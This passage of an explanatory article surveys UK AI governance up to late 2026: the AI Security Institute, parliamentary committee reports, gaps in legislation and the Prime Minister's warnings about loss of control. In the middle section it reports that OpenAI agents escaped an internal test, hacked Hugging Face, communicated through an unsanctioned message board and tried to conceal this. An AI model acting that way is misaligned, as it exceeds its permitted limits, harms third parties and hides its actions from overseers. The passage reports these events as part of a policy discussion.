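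The institute also examines companies' products, whereas the Office proposed by Lord Arbuthnot's committee would have examined whether government departments had plans that would work. The institute can tell ministers that a model helps people to carry out cyberattacks, but it does not audit whether hospitals could keep running through one. It therefore gives Britain an expert body on AI, but not an independent check on the country's readiness for an AI emergency.

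The Lords Communications and Digital Committee directly discussed existential risk from AI, which no member of Lord Arbuthnot's committee had pursued in its session on technology, in its 2024 report on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). It gave such a catastrophe a "non-zero likelihood", though it considered the wider alarm exaggerated. Its report came just over two years after that of Lord Arbuthnot's committee, and the appearance of ChatGPT in between accounts for much of the difference in how they treated the risk.

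By 2026, the public risk register also had an entry on "technology and AI". Several witnesses had asked in 2021 for broader treatment of technology, but five years of rapid progress in AI would have been reason enough to add the entry.

### Promises of legislation

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the laws it intends to pass. Rough reported that the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI as of October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

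Responsibility within government also moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the science and technology department that had housed the institute. Peers asked an urgent question about the change, and Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that ministers were under pressure to clarify funding and strategy. Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI, with a seat at the cabinet table and posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. Toby Ord's plan for a chief risk officer had depended on finding a minister with enough authority to take responsibility for AI risk, and Narayan comes closer to that than anyone did in 2021. Narayan attributed the decision to the Prime Minister and did not mention the Lords report.

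That same month, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the limits of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote in a letter to Narayan that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to Rough, the agents also tried to conceal what they had done.

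The incident doesn't fit well with the idea of AI as a chronic risk, because it was sudden, had a victim and required a response within hours or days. Ministers seem to have recognised this, since they announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. *Computer Weekly* likened the team to first responders for cyberattacks. AI can still be a chronic risk to jobs or public trust, but it now plainly belongs among the acute risks as well.

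### The gaps that critics see

Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case that they are not. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Because companies co-operate by choice, the institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an accident. If its tests suggest that a model is dangerous and the company's own tests suggest otherwise, the company is not obliged to act.

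The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework. Besides statutory access to models, they include:

- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on models that companies train and use internally before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The Hugging Face incident exposed the gap on internal use most directly, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's own evaluation. A law that covered only released products would not have applied. The MPs also listed loss of control among the dangers that might outpace the country's ability to manage them. No member of the Lords committee had raised that subject in its session on technology.

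A second criticism is that regulation lacks co-ordination. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them. Its examples, such as prisoner profiling and facial recognition, are far from extreme risks, but witnesses had described the same weakness in 2021, when they warned that no department might be properly responsible for a technology spread across all of them.

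Narayan (2026) gave the government's answer in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said, but law would not be enough without expert institutions. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He called the institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts, a brilliant part of the British state.

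A regulator needs enough expertise to understand the models, but the history of factory inspection weakens his argument. The factory inspectors had laws to enforce. As of 2026, Britain has set up the institute without first passing the legislation the MPs were asking for, so it has no laws to enforce.

In mid-October the government moved towards one of the missing powers by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that its inquiry would assess the bill's proposed protections against the evidence.

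If it passes in that form, the clause would formally address the gap in access to models. But most leading developers are in the United States or China, and a British inspector could do little if one of them refused entry. The government would have to rely on the company's wish to keep doing business in Britain. That would give it little control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run once the developer publishes them.

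Giving the institute stronger legal powers also carries a risk. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies that now willingly share unreleased models might share less with a body that could punish them. This objection is serious, but it is weakest when a company already has something to hide, which is when legal access matters most.

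On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Speaking to a committee of MPs on 30 November, Burnham called for an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

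The Prime Minister told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon begin to improve itself without human direction, as Josh Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). He said countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In 2021, an official could have left loss of control out of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) because it was unlikely to happen within two years. If the Prime Minister is right about the timing, that reason would no longer apply.
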